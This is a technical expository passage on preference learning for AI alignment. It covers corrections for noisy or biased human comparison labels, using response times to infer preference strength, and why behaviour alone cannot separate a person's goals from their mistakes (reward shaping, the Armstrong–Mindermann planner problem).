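A developer can also have the model predict the recorded label, including any flips, instead of correcting the loss. If the model's probability for the true label being A is p, the probability that the recorded label is A is (1−e)·p + e·(1−p), and the model can be trained on the recorded labels by ordinary maximum likelihood. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls this "forward" correction and the subtraction above "backward" correction. Both give the right answer with unlimited data, but forward correction often did better in the paper's experiments, perhaps because backward correction combines losses with coefficients of very different sizes.

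Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss of the forward kind for reward models, the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss, and one for DPO, called UDPO. With Δ for the recorded winner's lead and a = e/(1−e), both have the form

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)]

(Here e^Δ is the exponential function, not the flip rate.) Apart from a constant, this is the negative log probability of the recorded label.

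URM reduces how strongly an implausible label pulls on the model. In ordinary training, the pull is one minus the probability the model gives the label, so a label with a probability of 1% has a pull of 0.99. Under URM with a flip rate of 20%, its pull is about 0.03, and the strongest pull comes from pairs that the model cannot yet separate well. This protects the model from misclicks on easy comparisons, but it also means that labels do little to correct the model's predictions when they are confident and wrong.

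The true flip rate is unknown, so developers have to choose a value for it. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does no harm, but they assume that without mistakes everyone would pick the same answer every time. If Ann's 75% is genuine and nobody mislabelled anything, a flip rate of 0.2 would turn it into (0.75 − 0.2)/0.6, or 92%. A flip rate of 0.3 would turn it into 112.5%, which is impossible, so training would push the gap between the two answers' scores up without limit. The method then discards the information about strength of preference that Bradley–Terry gets from inconsistent choices.

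Wang and colleagues compared methods on Anthropic's dialogue data (HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), using the original human labels and versions with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.2-3B's answers after preference training that GPT-5 judged better than its answers before training.

| Method | HH: 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | TL;DR: 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
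|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

UDPO usually performed best, but Dr. DPO, which guards against unfavourable shifts in the training data, was clearly the best on the noisiest summaries. IPO did as well as UDPO on the original summaries, even though it doesn't model flipped labels. It trains the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount instead of an ever larger one. Some of the gain over DPO may therefore come from avoiding extreme scores rather than from correcting flipped labels.

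### Working out which raters to trust

Using a single flip rate assumes that careful and careless annotators mislabel equally often. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; earlier versions were called RPO and LCPO) estimates a reliability for each rater, which is the share of their labels that are correct. It uses expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that here alternates between guessing which labels are correct and refitting the model.

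Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.7 labels A as the better option, and the current model gives A a 0.2 probability of being better. The probability that A is better and she labelled it correctly is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that B is better and she labelled it incorrectly is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Her label is therefore correct with probability 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37.

The learner then refits the model, counting the comparison as 0.37 of a label for A and 0.63 of a label for B. Ordinary training would pull the model's probability for A from 0.2 towards 1, whereas RE-PO pulls it towards 0.37. The learner then updates the rater's reliability to the average probability that her labels are right. If the model gave her two other labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, they are right with probability 0.95 and 0.90, and her reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.74. In practice, the learner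 moves her reliability only part of the way towards this average after each batch of data, then repeats the cycle.

When all raters share one reliability, RE-PO with the DPO loss maximises the same likelihood as UDPO, except that it estimates the flip rate from the data. Cao and colleagues had to assume a shared reliability in their main experiments because the datasets didn't record who gave which label. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of the eight pairings of model and training method. rDPO, which did well in Wang and colleagues' tests, scored below plain DPO on both models.

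Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, where RE-PO raised the Llama model's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. They prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This condition is demanding because the purpose of training is to learn those preferences. They acknowledge that a model that starts out badly wrong can give wrong labels high confidence.

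Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, judge raters by comparing them with each other instead of with the model. Their method, RGPO, uses Dawid and Skene's 1979 technique to estimate how often each rater answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. Leaving ties aside, suppose one rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks A and two with a reliability of 0.6 pick B. The first rater contributes odds of 9 to 1 for A, and each of the others divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves A favoured by 4 to 1 even though most raters picked B.

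RGPO then drops the comparisons it infers to be ties and gives more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. On MultiPref, it classed 29% of comparisons as ties, against 12% under simple vote pooling. If the raters are equally reliable, a comparison that splits them three to two still gets a weight of 0.51, against 0.88 for a unanimous one. A version that gave such splits almost no weight did no better than plain DPO, although Huang and colleagues suggest that its training signal was too weak overall.

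With Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, RGPO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. It also helped on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one rater, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement on HelpSteer2 to identifying unreliable people. Much of it may come from separating contested comparisons from clear ones.

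### Treating mistakes as rare exceptions

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the flip rate. Their method, R3M, adds a separate adjustment δ to the recorded winner's lead in each comparison and a penalty of λ·δ to the training loss. When a label already fits, an adjustment would add more in penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss, so most adjustments are zero. With λ = 0.5, a recorded winner that leads gets no adjustment, and one that trails by 3 gets an adjustment of 3. This caps the pull of any label at λ. The implausible label from before, which had a pull of 0.99 in ordinary training and 0.03 under URM, would have a pull of 0.5.

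R3M assumes that wrong labels are rare but makes no assumption about why they are wrong. Bukharin and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reward if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million. The theorem doesn't cover a constant flip rate of 20%, however small the adjustments are.

In simulated robot tasks, where the simulator supplies the correct reward, R3M beat ordinary reward learning in all but one of 27 settings. The settings included simulated raters who gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and others who got the clearest comparisons wrong. With Llama-2 7B, R3M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on Reddit summaries, with Claude 3 as the judge. It adjusted 1.2% of the labels in the dialogues and 10.8% in the summaries. Im and Li cite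 work that estimates the noise in the same family of dialogue data at above 25%. The 1.2% and 25% figures use different definitions of a wrong label, and we can't tell from the data which definition is right.

### When the errors lean one way

All the formulas with a single e assume that A-labels and B-labels flip equally often. Suppose 60% of true labels favour A, but 40% of those are recorded as B and no true B is recorded as A. Then only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of recorded labels favour A, and more data would only make the learner more confident, wrongly, that B is better.

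The usual correction makes this worse. The overall share of wrong labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, so a learner who knew that figure exactly and applied the symmetric formula would get (0.36 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.48), or 23% for A. To recover the true 60%, she needs both flip rates. If e_A is the rate for true A-labels and e_B the rate for true B-labels, the true share is (recorded share − e_B)/(1 − e_A − e_B), which here is 0.36/0.6. Natarajan and colleagues' correction allows for two rates but needs them as inputs.

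*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that in preference data the two error rates reduce to their average if the order of each pair is random. This works for errors that depend on position. For example, if A's true share is 60%, and annotators wrongly reject 40% of the better answers shown first and none of those shown second, A's recorded share is 36% when it comes first and 76% when it comes second. If A comes first half the time, its average share is 56%, which keeps it ahead.

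Shuffling the order of the answers can't correct a bias that favours one answer wherever it appears. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. If B came from GPT-4, A's share would be 36% whichever answer came first.

Flip rates also vary from one comparison to the next. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Flips are also hardest to find in those comparisons. In simulations where the truth was known, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) detected flips more precisely as the comparisons became clearer, but concluded that no method can undo flips on close calls.

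### What counted as the correct label

To say that a method recovers the truth, researchers need a truth to compare it with, and they have chosen very different ones.

| Work | Source of the "correct" label |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | An expert's preference in the survey of noise rates; a large reward model in the experiments |
| Im and Li | The dataset's own labels, before the researchers flipped some |
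| Wang and colleagues | The original human labels, before the researchers flipped some |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4o's labels, when testing the estimates of reliability |
| Bukharin and colleagues | The simulator's reward for robots; Claude 3's opinion as a check for text |
| Huang and colleagues | The answer that best explains the pattern of agreement among raters |

Artificially flipping labels is the cleanest test of a correction method, because the researchers know which labels they changed. Success shows that the method can remove the noise they added, but not that the disagreement already in the data was noise of the same kind. Huang and colleagues are careful to describe their inferred preference as a statistical summary that need not be the one correct answer, though they then train on it as if it were.

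The distinction matters most for a rater who holds a consistent minority view. Suppose most raters take "helpful" to mean informative, while one takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and the two standards favour the same answer in 60% of comparisons. Once the model has learned the majority's standard, her estimated reliability will be around 0.6. If she then chooses a supportive answer that the model gives a 5% chance of being preferred, RE-PO estimates a 7% chance that her label is right. If the standards agreed in only 40% of comparisons, her estimated reliability would fall below one half, and the method would treat her choice of one answer as evidence for the other.

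A rater who holds a minority view might give exactly the same answers if asked again, whereas a careless rater with the same estimated reliability would not. None of these methods uses repeated answers from the same person, so they cannot distinguish the two. The win rates don't resolve this either, because a language model judge whose scores reflect the majority's idea of helpfulness would rate the removal of the minority view as an improvement.

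## Why the shape of the noise matters, and what response times add

Random utility models such as Bradley–Terry, and most corrections for mislabelled comparisons, assume that a person prefers whichever option she picks more often. This is safe only if the noise in her answers is symmetric, meaning that it is equally likely to overstate or understate an option's value by any given amount.

### A majority choice with the lower utility

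Suppose Ann often eats at a canteen that serves a curry (x) and a soup (y). On 70% of days the curry appeals to her slightly more, by 1 unit of utility. On the other 30% her stomach is unsettled and the curry seems 5.67 units worse. She picks the curry 70% of the time, yet the average difference is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5.67) ≈ −1

so the curry's mean utility is lower than the soup's by 1. A Bradley–Terry learner who saw only her choices would put the curry ahead by 0.85.

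Higher choice shares don't rule this out. Suppose Ann picks x with frequency p, and prefers it to the alternative by 1 unit whenever she picks it. Then x still has the lower mean utility if she prefers the alternative by more than p/(1−p) units the rest of the time. That threshold is 2.33 units when p is 70%, and 99 units when p is 99%.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, state the general result, which specialists already knew: if the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. A learner could write down any utilities at all, in any order, and then find noise for each pair that averages zero and reproduces the observed shares. More data would only measure the shares more precisely. (Not knowing how a person's reasoning goes wrong creates a separate problem of the same kind.)

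Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from the same paper, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. An amount m is worth m^α to her, and α, her attitude to risk, varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. She takes the certain dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the gamble never seems more than 0.83 units worse than the dollar and sometimes seems 2.31 units better, so its mean utility is about 0.05 higher. A learner who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the dollar.

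### Whether the mean is the true preference

Random utility models define noise as averaging zero, so removing the noise leaves the mean utility. That is the sense in which Ann "really" prefers the soup, odd as it may seem to say so. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues focus on the mean for this reason and say that the relevance of other summaries is not obvious.

The obvious alternative to the mean is to define the true preference by the median difference between x and y. The median is positive exactly when the person picks x more than half the time, so choice frequencies would reveal the preference with no assumptions about noise. By this definition, Ann prefers the curry. Thurstone's scale, which used the most common impression, would also put the curry ahead. With normal or logistic noise, the mean and the median coincide, so users of Bradley–Terry never have to choose between them.

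One argument for the mean is that it always gives a consistent ranking. If x is ahead of y by 1 on average and y is ahead of z by 2, then x is ahead of z by 3. Medians can produce a cycle, as they would for Jim's adviser, who picked each meeting place over the next one two times out of three. The mean also accounts for how much is at stake. If the canteen had to serve Ann the same dish every day, the soup would make many lunches slightly duller but spare her some miserable afternoons.

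But the mean depends on a choice of units. In the gambling example, a dollar is worth exactly 1 unit on every occasion. Suppose we instead fix the value of $20 at 1 unit on every occasion and rescale everything else to match. None of her choices change, but the gamble's mean utility is now about 0.05 *lower* than the dollar's. We can't tell from her choices which scaling is right, because that depends on whether it is a dollar or $20 that matters the same amount to her on every occasion.

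The mean is therefore a sensible definition when the variation reflects real changes in what the options are worth to the person, and we can compare those changes using something other than her choices. If the variation is just misperception, the mean is a convention, because we have no particular reason to expect errors of perception to cancel in the mean rather than in the median.

### Close decisions take longer

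Economists traditionally ignored how long people take to choose. According to *Time is Knowledge* (2024), they have only recently begun to use response times to estimate things like willingness to pay and strength of preference.

People generally decide more slowly when the options are closer in value. Psychologists have found this for questions with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. It also holds for choices between gambles and between earlier and later payments. This looks strange to an economist, because people spend the most time on the decisions where they have the least to gain. The usual explanation is that it takes longer to discover that two values are nearly equal than to notice that one is much larger.

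This regularity could reveal Ann's lopsided preferences. She would refuse the curry at once on a bad day but hesitate before picking it on an ordinary day.

### A test that works for any noise

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in the published version of *Time Will Tell*, turned the regularity into a test. Let p be the share of occasions on which a person picks x. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x-choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_y(t) the same for her y-choices. If

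F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_x(t) for every t

then the mean utility of x is at least as high as that of y, whatever the shape of the noise.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives (1 − p)·F_y(t) ≤ p·F_x(t). The condition holds if, for every time limit t, she chose x at least as often as y among the choices she made within that limit.

The proof assumes that she answers faster when the difference she feels on that occasion is larger, in either direction. The choices she makes within t seconds are then those where the felt difference exceeded some size s. If it was above +s she picked x, and if it was below −s she picked y. So the condition means that, for every s, a felt difference above +s is at least as likely as one below −s. The mean difference equals

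∫ [P(difference > s) − P(difference < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity

and no part of this integral is negative, so the mean can't be negative either. The learner doesn't need to know how many seconds go with how large a difference.

Suppose Ann's response time in seconds is 6 divided by the size of the felt difference. She then takes 6 seconds to pick the curry and about 1 second to pick the soup. Her colleague Ben also picks the curry 70% of the time, but his times are more mixed. The table shows counts of their choices over 100 lunches.

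| Time limit | Ann: curry / soup | Ben: curry / soup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 / 30 | 20 / 15 |
| 4 seconds | 0 / 30 | 45 / 24 |
| 8 seconds | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |

If the curry also leads at every time limit in between, Ben prefers it. He passes the test even though, within 2 seconds, he makes half of his soup choices but fewer than a third of his curry choices. Ann fails the test at 2 seconds, so the learner can't conclude that she prefers the curry.

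The learner can't conclude that Ann prefers the soup either, because the soup loses 70 to 30 once the time limit is long enough. Her response times fit felt differences of +1 and −5.67, but if speed rises very steeply with the felt difference, they also fit +1 and −1.1, which would give the curry the higher mean. The test can confirm a majority choice or withhold judgement, but it can never overturn one. When it confirms one, the median and the mean agree on any scale where a larger difference means a faster answer, so the result doesn't depend on how the true preference is defined.

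Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when the noise is symmetric, as in Bradley–Terry, the better option always passes the test. A learner who assumes Bradley–Terry would reach the same ranking with the test, and would avoid a mistake if that assumption were wrong. Some extra randomness in the response times does no harm, as long as it is independent of the choice and doesn't systematically make easy decisions slower than hard ones.

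### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

A learner that assumes symmetric noise can also use response times to rank options that the person has never compared. Suppose Ann usually picks a curry over a salad and over a sandwich. Those choices don't show whether she prefers the salad or the sandwich. But if she hesitates before rejecting the salad and rejects the sandwich at once, the salad is probably closer to the curry in value, and so better than the sandwich.

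When response times vary, the learner should measure how slow she is by the time within which she picks the curry on half of *all* occasions, not by her average or median time. The longer this time is, the smaller the gap. This measure works because, with symmetric noise, the felt difference exceeds its own mean on exactly half of all occasions, and those are the occasions on which she picks the curry fastest. If she picks the curry 80% of the time, the learner uses the time within which she makes 62.5% of her curry choices, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

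Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that the 2021 paper tested this method on choices between snacks and predicted 81% of new choices correctly. They applied the method to two datasets in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the first dataset and 72% in the second. The standard methods, which assume one formula for the utility and another for the noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%, respectively.

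These gains are large, and they come from real people's response times. But the predictions assume symmetric noise, so they don't test the theorem that holds for any noise. Correctly predicting what someone will usually pick also doesn't show that the option has the higher mean utility, which is the question in Ann's case. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed that the noise has the same shape for every pair, to predict exact choice frequencies, the method's advantage disappeared.

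### The drift-diffusion model

Most work on learning rewards from response times uses a more specific account of how people decide, the drift-diffusion model. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed it to explain choices and response times together. In the model, a person comparing x and y accumulates evidence, starting from zero. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap v, while random jitter pushes it up and down. When it reaches an upper barrier at +a she picks x, and when it reaches a lower barrier at −a she picks y. The simplest version implies that

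P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formula for the choice probability is Bradley–Terry again, with the utilities multiplied by 2a. If we score a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av), so dividing it by the mean time gives v/a. The table shows the case a = 1.

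| Utility gap v | Picks x | Mean decision time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 4 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choice share barely changes but the mean response time halves. Response times therefore help most with strong preferences, where choices show little beyond which option the person prefers.

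Response times can also help settle whether Ben, who earlier picked A over B 90% of the time to Ann's 75%, cares more about the difference or just chooses more carefully. If Ben has the same utility gap as Ann but a barrier twice as high, he will take about three times as long as she does. If he has the same barrier but a gap twice as large, he will take about 20% less time. This assumes the jitter is equally strong in both of them.

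The model again assumes symmetric noise. The mean choice always has the same sign as the majority choice, so for Ann's lunches the formula would rank the curry higher, however fast she refuses it. We could at least tell from her response times that the model is wrong, because in the simplest version people take equally long on average whichever option they pick.

### Learning rewards from response times

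*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) had already compared this kind of model with the usual logistic one for predicting people's choices in new settings. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it in a system that asks a person questions to learn which of many items she likes best, within a fixed amount of her time. The system estimates how much she values each feature of the items by fitting the ratio of mean choice to mean time. The motivating example is an online shop whose customers skip almost everything. The choices look identical, but a customer who skips a product instantly probably likes it less than one who pauses first.

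They took three datasets of human choices and response times, fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, and tested the system on simulated versions of those people. In all three, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. Because the simulated people followed the model exactly, the experiment shows only how much response times would help if the model were true.

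The ratio requires a mean time for each pair, but in RLHF most pairs appear only once. A learner then has to predict the mean time from the content of the answers, and any error in the prediction carries over to the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training loss that largely cancels such errors:

[Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t]²

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T the observed time, t the predicted mean time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward gap, and r the estimate being trained. Suppose the true gap is 2, and t and r₀ are both 10% too high. Dividing the mean choice by t would give 1.82, which is 9% too low. The new loss gives 2.02, because its remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀.

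Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly. Their method also had lower error on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with an existing reward model.

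*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference when the same annotator gives both answers under similar conditions. It doesn't convert seconds into utility. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model so that faster ones tend to get larger score gaps. For example, a comparison decided in 1.2 seconds should get a larger gap than one the same annotator decided in 2.3. A comparison with nothing to rank it against gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

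With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues used real times from the MultiPref dataset. They suggest that these times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several categories and write justifications. The method worked on MultiPref when they ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, which raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly one person prefers an answer, since four people can all slightly prefer the same one.

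Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) report the clearest gain from using real human response times, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They train a network to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining. They prove that a simplified network of this kind can't always learn a new person's rewards from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also receives response times. This limit comes from the network's design, because choices in their setting follow the Bradley–Terry formula with known features, and ordinary logistic regression would recover the rewards from those choices alone.

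The test with real response times used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. Given 16 choices from people unlike those in its training data, the network predicted further choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. With only 4 choices, response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5%. People made these decisions quickly, about familiar foods they had already rated one by one, so the decisions are much easier to time than judgements of long chatbot answers.

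### When a fast answer is not a strong preference

A recorded response time includes everything a person does before answering. When someone compares two long chatbot answers, most of that time will be reading. If reading takes 60 seconds and deciding takes between 1 and 4, the total hardly varies with the strength of preference, and differences in the answers' length could easily affect it more. Li and colleagues found in simulations that including the time spent taking in the question made little difference, but they treated that time as the same for every question. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the MultiPref comparisons by length as well as by annotator, and the times still didn't help.

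Distraction lengthens response times for reasons unrelated to the options, so an annotator who stops to answer the phone looks almost indifferent. Li and colleagues warn that attention varies a lot among crowd workers, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers. This might work in a laboratory, but would be hard to do for hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

Habit causes the opposite error. Someone who always orders the soup, or always clicks on the left-hand answer, may do so in a second without feeling strongly about it. The theorem for arbitrary noise doesn't prevent this error, because it still requires that faster answers come from larger felt differences.

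A fast answer may also mean that the person doesn't care. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) model time as something people invest to make better decisions, and predict that they won't spend it on choices that don't matter. They acknowledge two findings that seem to contradict this model: in some studies, people took longer over gambles of similar value, and slower decisions contained more errors. But an annotator paid a fixed sum per comparison has a good reason to hurry, and all the reward-learning methods above would treat her careless clicks as strong preferences.

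Repeating questions could help tell these cases apart. People should nearly always repeat a fast answer that reflects a strong preference, whereas a fast careless click is as likely to change as to stay the same. Habitual answers would also repeat, unless the learner swapped the positions of the options.

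## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Asking a question again can reveal answers that vary by chance, but it doesn't help with someone like Carl, who buys a packet of cigarettes every time he runs out. He may enjoy smoking, or he may want to quit and keep failing. If a learner knew that Carl always chose what best satisfied his own preferences, watching him in different circumstances would remove most of the ambiguity about what he wants. But if he may be making mistakes, no amount of watching can establish which explanation is right.

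### What stays unclear when people choose well

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As with Ann's utilities, the learner can't recover an added constant or the overall scale of Carl's rewards, but an assistant that got only these wrong would still serve him well.

*Reward shaping* causes more trouble because it moves reward from one moment to another. Carl passes a shop every evening. If he is out of cigarettes, he buys a packet. If he still has a packet, he walks past and finishes it by the next evening. Suppose he values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 times the same reward today. One reward function gives him 5 for buying a packet when he is out and nothing for walking past. Another gives him −4 for buying, because of the price, and 10 the next evening for having a packet to smoke. Since −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, the purchase is worth the same to him under both reward functions, and he behaves identically.

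The general recipe is to choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, called a potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

where γ is the discount (0.9 for Carl) and E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the situation that follows. In Carl's case, Φ is 10 when he has a packet and 0 when he is out. Whatever potential one step subtracts, the next step adds back, so the total for every plan changes by the same amount, the potential of the starting situation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof for people who choose noisily, by the logit formula. Kang also restates a theorem of Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar: if the learner knows the discount and the effects of each action, shaping is the only ambiguity left.

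Reward functions that fit Carl's present behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour when his circumstances change. Suppose his flatmate starts throwing away two packets in three before he can smoke them. If his pleasure comes from the purchase, buying is still worth 5 and he carries on. If it comes from the smoking, buying is now worth −4 + 0.9 × 10/3 = −1, and he stops. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a self-driving car could fail on country roads for this reason if it learned its rewards from city traffic without separating what drivers want from how city traffic behaves.

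The learner could identify the right reward function by watching Carl after the flatmate intervenes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Economists can rarely arrange a second environment, so they often assume they already know the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a known cost.

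Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong predictions. In Carl's case, for example, setting the reward for walking past to zero in both situations implies that he enjoys the buying itself. If he actually enjoys the smoking, the learner will wrongly predict that he will keep buying after the flatmate steps in.

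The learner can answer some questions without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that behaviour may determine a quantity if every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same value for it. One example is how much better off Carl is, when he is out, if he buys rather than walks past, counting all later consequences. Shaping adds the same potential to both totals, so the difference between them doesn't change.

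### A person as a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the person chooses well. It describes a person as a *reward* and a *planner*. The reward is what the person wants, and the planner is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Together they produce a *policy*, a list of what the person would do in every situation. Boltzmann rationality is one possible planner, and a learner that adopts it already assumes what Carl's mistakes look like.

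They also make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming it has the whole policy, including what Carl would do if his flatmate threw away his cigarettes, if the price doubled or if he moved abroad. A second environment resolved the shaping problem, but it can't help here because the learner has no more behaviour to observe.

Their first theorem is that for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. With this planner, Carl would buy cigarettes whether he wanted wealth, poverty or world peace.

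Armstrong and Mindermann identify three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour without explaining it. The table shows these pairs for Carl, along with an explanation a friend of his might give.

| Explanation | Reward when out (buy / walk past) | Reward with a packet (buy / walk past) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, no goals | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores the reward and follows his habits |
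| Greedy planner, rewarded for whatever he does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalised for whatever he does | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Wants to quit, but gives in to cravings | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Takes the highest reward, except that he always buys when he is out |

In every row, Carl buys a packet when he has run out and walks past the shop when he still has one. An assistant that acted on the indifferent explanation would have no reason to do anything for him. If it acted on the greedy explanation, it would help him carry on as he is, and if it acted on the anti-greedy one, it would try to reverse everything he does. Only the friend's explanation would lead it to keep him out of the shop.

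One result in the economists' models closely resembles the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its choice probability always fits the data perfectly and makes the behaviour optimal. This reward is a shaped version of the true one if the person chooses well, but otherwise it represents their mistakes as goals.

A learner that uses Bayes' rule runs into the same problem. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that Carl enjoys smoking and that he wants to quit. It also assigns probability q to his being someone who always acts on his goals, and 1 − q to his being someone who buys cigarettes whenever he runs out, whatever he wants. If he enjoys smoking, he will certainly buy, and if he wants to quit, he will buy with probability 1 − q. After one purchase, the probability that he enjoys smoking is 1/(2 − q), which is 91% if q is 0.9 and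 53% if q is 0.1. Another thousand purchases would not change either result, because a man who always gives in and a man who enjoys smoking both buy every time they run out. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot, by itself, establish how they ought to be.

### How much the ambiguity could cost

A robot that doesn't know which reward is right might try to limit its policy's *regret*, which is how far the result falls short of the best the robot could have achieved for the person. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that if any reward might be the true one, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to the planner problem.

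The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Suppose that, on one view of what Carl wants, the robot could do anything from 10 units of good to 10 units of harm. The opposite view reverses the sign of each outcome. If the robot achieves x on the first view, it achieves −x on the second, so its regret is 10 − x on the first and 10 + x on the second. These add up to 20, so at least one must be 10 or more, which is half the maximum regret. The robot can keep its worst-case regret to 10 by hedging so that x is zero.

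*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes the result as unsurprising, since allowing every possible distortion removes any connection between what the robot observes and the true reward. The bound also covers implausible rewards, such as Carl wanting the opposite of everything he pursues. The result is a reason to add some assumption about people, but it doesn't predict how badly a robot with sensible assumptions would do.

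### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Impossibility results like this are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a learner that favours simple curves will choose a straight line over a zigzag. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remedy fails for planners and rewards.

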